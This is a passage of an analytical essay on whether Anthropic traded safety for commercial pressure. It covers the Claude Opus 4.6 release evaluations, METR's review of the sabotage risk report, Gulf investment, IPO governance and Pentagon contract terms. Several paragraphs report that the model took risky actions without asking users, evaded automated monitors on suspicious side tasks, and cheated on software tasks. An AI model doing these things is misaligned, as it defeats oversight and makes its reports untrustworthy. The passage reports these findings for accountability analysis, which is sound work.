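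The outlets' use of the letter is also somewhat circular. Sharma did not say what the pressures were, so they filled the gap with Gulf money, military work or a hurried release. They then treated his departure as confirmation that these were compromises; The Decoder called it "all the more telling". But because the outlets used these examples to interpret the letter, it cannot also be independent evidence for them. If Sharma had something else in mind, his resignation does not strengthen the examples as evidence against Anthropic.

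## Was Claude Opus 4.6 released at the expense of safety?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, four days before Sharma posted his letter. The company tested the model at length first, and the main outside reviewer agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But Anthropic could no longer answer one important question about the model's abilities with automated tests, so it relied largely on a small survey of its own staff.

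### What the model was for

Opus 4.6 was an upgrade to Opus 4.5, released in November. It could work on tasks for longer and more reliably, according to Reuters' *Anthropic releases AI upgrade as market punishes software stocks* (2026). Anthropic promoted it for financial research in particular. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) described how it could go through company data, regulatory filings and market information to produce an analysis that would normally take a person days. It was also meant to be better at spreadsheets, presentations and programming. Businesses pay for this kind of work, and sales to them made up about 80% of Anthropic's business, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026).

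Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 during a fall in software shares that it had helped to start. Earlier that week it had released plug-ins that adapted a tool called Claude Cowork to particular industries. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* that investors panicked that such tools would make traditional business software obsolete. In *Anthropic’s Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity*, Olson (2026) put the week's losses at $300 billion, well below the trillion dollars in Nolan's headline, and doubted that anyone could trace a market fall to a single trigger. On the day of the launch, shares in the financial data company FactSet fell by 9%, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic and OpenAI released updates in the midst of a market sell-off*.

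Anthropic therefore had a strong commercial reason to keep releasing products, and it was releasing them quickly. Olson noted that the company, with roughly 2,000 employees, said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. That pace is weak evidence of whether Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 properly, because a new feature for an existing model doesn't need the same safety assessment as a new model.

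### How Anthropic decided to release it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model and the tests run on it, also explains how the company decided to release it. Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity teams and a new team, Takeoff Intel, tested the model and wrote up their findings. A separate stress-testing team criticised the write-up. Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided that ASL-3 safeguards were enough.

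Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations. A low score on one of these lets Anthropic be fairly confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score is inconclusive, because success on a simplified task doesn't prove that the model could do the dangerous thing in real life. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training, and generally counted the highest score among them.

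By February 2026 many of these tests were no longer useful. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, and Anthropic wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area. The RSP set no threshold for hacking ability, so these results could not have triggered stricter safeguards under the policy.

In biology, the next threshold was CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic's automated tests for it were mostly too easy by then, so the company relied on trials with human experts. In one trial, people with doctorates in molecular biology scored about twice as high with a Claude model as with only the internet. But the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4, although it found this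 "less clear" than it would have liked.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 overall and refused harmless requests less often than other recent Claude models. However, when using a computer, it sometimes took risky actions without asking the user. It had also become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. So the results in particular areas give some support to the speculation that Anthropic had shipped a less safe model, but the overall results do not.

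### The AI R&D-4 decision

The hardest judgement concerned AI R&D-4, the threshold for AI that could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic worried that such AI could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and limiting risk no longer worked. It removed the threshold from its policy later that month.

Anthropic began with automated tests and had set a level of performance on each that would count as a warning. The table shows some of the results.

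| Task | Warning level | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI hardware | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental setup |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86, so not reached |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests passed | 66%, so not reached |
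| Complete a set of small AI research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code in the first task 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks but fell short on a couple, and Anthropic decided that the tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The tests also did not show that it had. Short tasks with clear scores don't measure whether a model can manage vague projects for weeks and work out what matters to the organisation, as a researcher must.

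Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it counted the final result as zero out of sixteen.

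The staff also said that Opus 4.6 could sometimes finish a week's work in less than a day with some human help, but that it struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic also looked at how its developers used the model day to day and found a significant number of real research tasks that it failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are probably better evidence than the survey's headline number, because they show what the model did rather than what people expected it to do.

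Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged doubts. On its policy page, it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the system card, it called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". The written rule had not changed, but Anthropic was less sure than before that it was complying with it.

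If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the RSP would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic was already using. It would also have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level, but Anthropic chose to write one anyway. The company therefore had little commercial reason to fudge the decision about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

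### The sabotage risk report

Anthropic published that written case, the *Sabotage Risk Report*, on 10 February. The report covers the risk that a model working inside an organisation might tamper with systems or decisions there. It does not cover people deliberately using the model to do harm.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found no evidence that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals, and thought such goals very unlikely. It was less confident about bad behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, and relied partly on its monitoring and security to deal with that.

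The system card supports South First's point that the report was already due when Sharma resigned. Several days before his letter became public, Anthropic said in the card that it had prepared the report and would publish it shortly after the launch. It had promised such reports to avoid relying on subjective judgements about the threshold.

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage risk report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, read the full version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage, but the removed material had little influence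 on its conclusions.

### What outside reviewers thought

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It worried most about evaluation awareness, because a model that detects it is being tested might behave well for that reason. METR thought Anthropic had not studied this problem enough. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat on software tasks more often than Opus 4.5, though it warned that the comparison was not rigorous. The cheating made METR suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed other bad behaviour of similar severity.

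In a summary of the review, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence on 5 February. The release turned out well by this measure, but the case for it was weaker when Anthropic made the decision than when METR endorsed the conclusion in March.

METR's sharpest criticism of the staff survey is in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined a later Anthropic report that used the same results. The review pointed out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%. All sixteen people could have chosen it while thinking there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague. The survey form also told staff that their answers would be a main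 input to the decision.

The follow-up conversations were also a problem because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any change to the result was likely to make it more reassuring. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question afterwards. "Zero out of sixteen" was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording in the later report.

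METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence in that later report did not adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model. It also believed that Anthropic could still build tests hard enough to show the limits of current models. If METR is right, Anthropic relied on a survey partly because it had not yet built better tests, and a company in less of a hurry could have waited until it had them.

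Other critics had similar concerns. In his Substack review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its system for making such decisions had "broken down", although he thought every other company's system was worse. His comment on the staff survey was "Yikes." *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to help run tests on itself. If the model had dangerous goals, it might have interfered with the results that Anthropic used to show that it had none.

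Anthropic had already acknowledged this danger in the system card. It said that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have such goals, and that it had found no sign of them in Opus 4.6. This only partly answers the objection, since the second point depends on the tests in question. But Anthropic also said in the sabotage report that it had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score the automated parts of its alignment audit, and that people had spent dozens of hours checking those models' work.

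Anthropic responded to METR's review by sending it a revised sabotage report on 3 March, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's independence was limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto it, and its check changed only the wording of one minor point.

### What a rushed release would look like

If Anthropic rushed Opus 4.6 out for commercial reasons, it might have skipped tests, lowered a standard the model would otherwise have failed, hurried its staff, or left safety work until after the launch. There should also be some sign that Anthropic chose the release date because of money or competition.

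There is little sign that Anthropic skipped important tests. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute examined the model before release. The American testers had only a week for their cybersecurity work but still found previously unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic left out three of Cybench's forty challenges, partly for lack of time, but this hardly matters because the model solved nearly all the others.

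The evidence on standards is more mixed. In one biology trial, experts used Claude to write a laboratory protocol, and Anthropic counted their critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Fewer mistakes meant more cause for concern about the model. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but it later relaxed this threshold to 1.8. It said the new figure better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into real laboratory work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, so the model would have passed under either standard, but the change could make it easier for a future model to pass.

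Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, while this one deliberately included other staff, who gave lower estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic sensibly reasoned that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But it had not decided in advance how many worrying answers would be too many, and without a fixed threshold people can favor the convenient conclusion without intending to.

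The evidence of haste is much stronger. Anthropic wrote that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that teams might accept code they did not fully understand while development timelines "remain compressed". Anthropic thus admitted that the schedule affected how it tested the model. It published the sabotage report five days after the launch, and METR began its review the next day, so customers were using the model before any outside reviewer had assessed the full argument that it was unlikely to commit sabotage.

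It is harder to show that commerce caused the haste, because there is no public evidence that a competitor, customer or investor set the release date. Anthropic did have reasons to want an impressive new model, since OpenAI released an update at about the same time and Anthropic was raising $30 billion that month. Competition is also the most obvious explanation for compressed timelines, and Amodei was soon talking about intense commercial pressure. But Anthropic went against its immediate commercial interest at least once, when it introduced stronger safeguards against hacking and warned that they might get in the way of some legitimate security work.

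Anthropic probably worked faster than it would have without competitors, and its evidence was somewhat weaker as a result. The published record does not show that Anthropic released a model its own rules would have prohibited.

### Was Sharma involved?

Neither Sharma's letter nor Anthropic's account of the release process connects him to the decision to release Opus 4.6. Sharma does not mention the model in his letter, and Anthropic did not name his team among those that tested it or criticised the findings.

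Sharma's most likely connection to the release of Opus 4.6 is through its safeguards. The plans for ASL-3 protection that Anthropic described in 2024 included classifiers like the ones he had worked on. He may well have known how Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, and he could have disliked what he saw or thought that the protections he had helped to build were good enough. Nothing he has published favours one possibility over the other.

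## Who funded Anthropic, and what could investors ask in return?

Three days after Sharma posted his letter, Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round whose investors included funds backed by the governments of Abu Dhabi and Qatar. Amodei had told staff the summer before that he was unhappy about taking such money but thought the company needed it. The need for capital therefore changed whom Anthropic would accept as an investor, but there is no public evidence that it weakened a safety test or a safeguard.

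### The $350 billion valuation

The talks that NDTV had mentioned ended on 12 February, when Anthropic (2026) announced its Series G funding round. The round raised $30 billion and increased the company's valuation from $350 billion to $380 billion, so its investors together bought about 8% of the company (30/380). Anthropic named 39 investors, including Microsoft and Nvidia, which had promised some of their money in an earlier announcement.

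The valuation was almost double that of the previous round. In September, Anthropic (2025) had raised $13 billion at $183 billion, the valuation Hawley was still using.

In February, Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion, which is its revenue over a short recent period, typically a month, scaled up to a full year. The price investors paid therefore valued the company at about 27 times its annual revenue. If Anthropic had stopped growing and all its revenue had been profit, it would have needed about 27 years to earn back that valuation. Investors clearly expected it to grow, and Anthropic said its run-rate revenue had risen more than tenfold in each of the past three years.

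Run-rate figures make a fast-growing company look bigger than its accounts do. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The February price was about 83 times that. But Anthropic later took in $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so the investors' optimism proved justified.

In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion in its Series H (Anthropic, 2026). Four days later, it confidentially sent US regulators a draft of the documents it needed to sell shares to the public. It priced those shares at $83 each in November, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). They began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The listing was the largest in history, according to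 Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the listing and a private sale to seven technology companies raised $119.5 billion in total.

The table compares the three prices. The revenue figure for November is four times the $16.8 billion that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported for the third quarter.

| Date | Event | Shares sold | Valuation | Yearly revenue at that pace | Valuation divided by revenue |
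|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing and private sale | $119.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, while its revenue grew almost fivefold. The valuation rose because sales grew, not because investors were willing to pay more for each dollar of revenue. If sales slowed, the share price would probably fall, which would hurt employees who own shares and make it harder to raise more money. This commercial pressure would be much the same whoever the investors were.

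### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic was wary of some Gulf investors well before 2026. In 2024 the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an early investor, was selling its Anthropic shares to repay creditors, and Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. Other Gulf buyers were allowed. A company belonging to Mubadala, a state-owned investment fund in Abu Dhabi, bought about $500 million of the shares. Hussain Sajwani, a private property developer from Dubai, bought $50 million, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The buyers paid FTX, so Anthropic received no money from these sales.

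Taking new money directly from Gulf governments was a bigger step. Amodei explained it to staff in a July 2025 Slack message that WIRED obtained. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that he told them the company planned to raise money from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and accepted that this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success", and that he was "not thrilled" about it.

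Amodei's main reason was the amount of money available. He thought investors in the Middle East had $100 billion or more to put into AI, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading developers without some of it. He also blamed competition. Anthropic had wanted the US government to stop AI companies from building very large data centres in the Gulf, partly because he expected the companies to compete for the region's favour by offering more and more. That effort had failed, and he felt it would do Anthropic too much harm to be the only company holding back.

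Amodei wanted the investment to be purely financial. He still objected to letting authoritarian governments have the hardware for training the most powerful models, because they might use it to dominate their neighbours or pressure democracies. He thought Anthropic should refuse if the investors asked for things like that, and he expected that it could still raise billions. But he acknowledged that the hope of more money in later rounds could give the investors some soft power and make refusing harder.

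The Decoder set the memo against Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a fund that owns a small part of Anthropic does not set those terms. However, if MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, sells its Anthropic shares at a profit, it can spend the proceeds on the computing power that Amodei worried about. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* describes how MGX also invests in data centres. MGX and its partners bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and promised $5 billion to expand it.

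### Which Gulf funds invested

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested in the September 2025 round, about six weeks after the memo became public. Gulf governments were more prominent in the Series G. Anthropic named MGX as one of the five firms that co-led the round and QIA as a significant investor. Abu Dhabi launched MGX with Mubadala and the technology company G42 as founding partners. According to Varghese, MGX held a stake in Anthropic before the Series G.

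For the Series H in May, Anthropic again listed MGX among the significant investors. It did not list QIA, although Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that the Qatari fund took part. Both accounts could be right, since Anthropic introduced its list with "include" and may have left out smaller investors. MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public, and its holding showed a gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading.

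Anthropic did not publish how much each fund invested. Dozens of firms shared the roughly 8% of the company sold in the Series G, so MGX and QIA must have received considerably less than that. Singapore had the most prominent part of any state. GIC, which The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* identified as Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the round with the American investment firm Coatue. GIC had also made a significant investment in the September round (GIC, 2026). Amodei's memo was about the Gulf, so counting every state-owned fund as evidence of the compromise he described would exaggerate that compromise.

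### What shareholders can make Anthropic do

Outside shareholders now have very little formal power over Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, but a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes, so they can outvote all the outside investors combined.

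Anthropic meant the founders' share to have this effect. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cited two people familiar with the plan who said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The largest outside holders, Amazon and Google, have no vote on general matters. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. The shares that MGX bought in the public offering carry votes, because Anthropic sold the public only Class A shares, but those votes are part of the 49.9% that cannot outvote the founders.

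However, most of this protection came too late to affect events in February. When the Gulf funds joined the Series G, the founders did not yet have their special share and the Trust had appointed only two of the five directors. Only some of Anthropic's shares carried votes, and outsiders could not tell which investors held them. Investors may have had more power then than they do now, though there is no public sign that they used it.

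*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has an investors' rights agreement, one of 33 documents it filed with its registration statement. Such agreements usually entitle large investors to financial information and help them sell their shares later. They rarely give investors a say in when the company releases a product. Groups of stockholders who have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough can also sue to enforce the Trust's own rules, and such a lawsuit could as easily protect the mission as threaten it.

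These arrangements protect Anthropic from impatient investors much better than from its own leaders. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Both groups own a lot of stock, so they gain if the company grows. If they came to care more about growth than about safety, the limits on outside shareholders would not stop them.

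### The suppliers' contracts

Many of the companies that sell Anthropic computing power also finance it, which gives them more leverage than its ordinary shareholders. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copy. Amazon's money becomes available as Anthropic takes up more of Amazon's computing capacity.

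Anthropic rents chip equipment from Broadcom and may pay with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of these notes. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt. Broadcom is therefore both a supplier and a lender to Anthropic, and it also became a shareholder in November when it bought about $1 billion of stock in the private sale.

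Google's revenue targets come closer to a direct conflict with safety than any other terms Anthropic has published. If Anthropic found a problem with a new model and delayed it for three months, it would lose sales and might miss a target. It could then lose access to funding just when it was earning less. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to decide that the problem was minor, even if nobody at Google mentioned it.

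By November, though, Anthropic needed the conditional money less. Google paid about $10 billion for shares in the private sale, which reduced the financing Anthropic could still request from it to $10 billion. Zinner also cautioned that the fact that suppliers have these contractual rights does not show that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic.

Anthropic's computing bills are probably the greater pressure. The company has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can easily afford the first year. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Even after spending all of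 that, it would still owe about $650 billion, which would have to come mostly from future customers, so a long pause in releasing models would be extremely expensive.

These contracts are also poor evidence of why Sharma resigned. The Broadcom agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, seven weeks after he left. He may have known that such deals were coming, but he did not mention them.

### Does Gulf money make Anthropic dependent?

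Critics of the Gulf investments worry that a company which expects to need more money will avoid annoying the people who might provide it, even if MGX and QIA have no votes and make no threats. Such a company might soften its public criticism of a government, support exports of AI chips to the Gulf, or eventually agree to a data centre it would once have refused. Amodei described the same danger in his memo, which makes it hard to dismiss as an outsider's suspicion. As he had predicted, MGX then came back for the Series H and the listing.

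A defender of the investments can reply that small financial stakes give the funds no say, and that refusing the money would have achieved little. MGX co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI, so Abu Dhabi would have owned part of the leading AI developers whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic is more careful than those companies, as it believes, refusing the money might only have helped them.

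The point about rivals is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic enriched dictators, since the dictators could have made similar profits elsewhere, but it does little to address the worry about dependence. Whether an investor can influence Anthropic doesn't depend on what other companies accept, and MGX may even have more influence because it can easily take its money to a competitor.

The better reply is that Anthropic had plenty of other investors. Dozens of firms joined the Series G, and by November demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price its shares above the original range. If Anthropic could replace an investor within days, it had little reason to grant that investor favours. This argument was weaker in July 2025, when Amodei thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf money. It could weaken again if investors lose enthusiasm for AI before Anthropic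 has paid for its computing.

Whether Anthropic has kept to Amodei's limits is hard to check from outside. Anthropic mentioned no Gulf data centre or other concession when it announced the Series G, but a company would be unlikely to disclose one in a press release. MGX said the Series H would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", which suggests it was at least happy to be seen funding safety work.

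### What changed, and did it affect safety standards?

Anthropic reportedly refused one Gulf state's money in 2024, but by early 2026 a state-backed Abu Dhabi firm was a co-lead in one of its largest rounds. Anthropic changed its practice mainly for commercial reasons. The chief executive said so in a message he did not write for the public, which makes it unusually good evidence.

It is less clear that a principle changed. Amodei gave up the idea that Anthropic should never enrich bad people, but there is little sign that the company had formally adopted it. The sale of FTX's shares had also already allowed an Abu Dhabi fund to profit. He kept the narrower principle that authoritarian governments should not control the most powerful AI hardware. The Decoder was therefore right to call the Gulf money a compromise forced by the need for capital, but this example is not enough to support its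 broader suggestion that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles.

The connection to safety standards is weaker still. The Responsible Scaling Policy in force when Sharma left would have required the same tests of Claude Opus 4.6 regardless of who owned the company. Gulf money could have affected those tests only indirectly, by helping Anthropic build powerful models sooner or by making its managers more anxious about growth. Money from any other large investor would have done the same.

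Anthropic's stock market filing gives more cause for concern on this point than its list of investors. Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, apparently to sound like a normal business. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The AI R&D-4 threshold was meant to catch something close to that ability. A company that tells shareholders its business depends on reaching a capability will find it awkward to treat that capability as a reason to stop. But this is one critic's reading of a document from October, and a company can describe a risk cautiously to investors and still test for it carefully.

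The timing also makes Gulf money an unlikely trigger for Sharma's resignation. Amodei's memo went to staff more than six months before Sharma left, and QIA first invested soon after the memo. Sharma may have counted both among the pressures he had seen "throughout" his time at Anthropic, but if they had been decisive, he would probably have left sooner.

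## Did military work and praise for Trump break with Anthropic's principles?

When Sharma left, Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon, a customer, over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had already allowed defence agencies more uses than it first said it would, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Less than three weeks after Sharma posted his letter, the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from all federal work.

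### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic began offering Claude to US intelligence agencies in June 2024, through Amazon cloud marketplaces for government customers. That November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was running on a Palantir platform cleared for data up to the "secret" level, one step below top secret. They expected it to help officials sort through large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make better decisions when time was short.

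Anthropic's military work grew in 2025. It built a separate family of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers. In July, it announced a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. By early 2026 Claude was the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military", as Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

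The Decoder attributed this work to the need to raise billions of dollars, but the sums don't fit that explanation well. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, about 1.4% of the run-rate revenue of $7 billion it reported in October 2025 and about 0.7% of the figure it reported in February 2026. Anthropic also offered Claude to the rest of the federal government for $1. A cheap deal can lead to a much bigger one, and defence contractors also buy Claude, but Anthropic had better ways to raise cash if that was its main aim.

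Anthropic explained its military work as strategic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Companies often give noble reasons for profitable work, but Amodei wrote that the same belief had led Anthropic to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By his figures, that was more than the Pentagon agreement could have brought in.

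### What Anthropic allowed and forbade

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, barred customers from using Claude to design or produce weapons, to track people without their consent, or for "battlefield management applications". It also let Anthropic agree to different terms with certain government customers if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate. So Anthropic had openly reserved the right to make exceptions five months before it announced the Palantir partnership.

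Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* still has that clause, and its ban on weapons work is now longer and covers targeting and fire control. The loosening took place in Anthropic's government contracts, so anyone who compared only the public policies would conclude that the company had become stricter about weapons.

Anthropic described the early exceptions in June 2024. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for instance to uncover sabotage campaigns or warn of military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic said all its other restrictions remained, including those on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

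The later terms became public because Anthropic sued the government. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set them out as undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The table compares them with the 2024 exceptions and with the terms Anthropic was prepared to accept by the end of its negotiations with the Pentagon.

| Use | Exceptions of June 2024 | Pentagon terms in January 2026 | Anthropic's final position |
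|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations forbidden | Offensive operations allowed | Allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | Fully autonomous weapons forbidden |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The change on cyber operations is the clearest sign that Anthropic's limits had moved. Few people who read the 2024 announcement would have expected it to permit offensive hacking, though the company could argue that an authorised attack on an enemy's computers is not "malicious".

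Anthropic also had little means of enforcing the limits that remained. Its safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system that produces them cannot block anything. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its models.

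This is closer to Sharma's own work on misuse than anything else in the military story, and it is a real difference in safeguards between customers. But a spy agency could hardly let a private company read its prompts, so secrecy may explain the difference better than money does.

### The praise for Trump

The Decoder did not say which praise it meant. The most likely candidate is a statement Amodei published in October 2025, when the White House was attacking Anthropic.

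Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described how the company had annoyed the administration by refusing to let law enforcement agencies use Claude for some kinds of surveillance. Then, on 14 October, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people about AI to get rules written in its favour, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

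Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should bring people as much benefit and as little harm as possible. He said Anthropic had "publicly praised President Trump's AI Action Plan" and recalled a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania.

The praise is fairly mild, and most of it concerns policies rather than the president. Anthropic applauded the Action Plan's promise of faster permits for data centres and power supplies, but some months earlier it had already asked the government to address AI's need for power. It also called for strict export controls and transparency standards as "crucial next steps".

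In the same statement, Amodei defended positions the administration disliked. He explained why Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, and why it had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. He also argued against letting China fill its data centres with American chips.

Even so, Anthropic was clearly seeking goodwill. In December, Amodei met officials and senators in Washington, a trip Jones (2025) described in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. Chris Liddell, the former Trump aide, joined the board four days after Sharma left. The Decoder was right that Anthropic had tried to get on with Trump, and a company with federal customers has commercial reasons to do so. But Amodei gave up none of the disputed policies in the statement.

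He also got little in return. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., declined to join the $30 billion funding round and cited Anthropic's advocacy, according to *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging emails and draft contract language on 4 December. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract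 for AI services.

Anthropic kept its limit on surveillance because it thought the law was out of date. Without a warrant, the US government can already buy detailed records of where Americans go and what they read online. Each record reveals little, but Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a picture of "any person's life" and do so for the whole population. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not rule that out.

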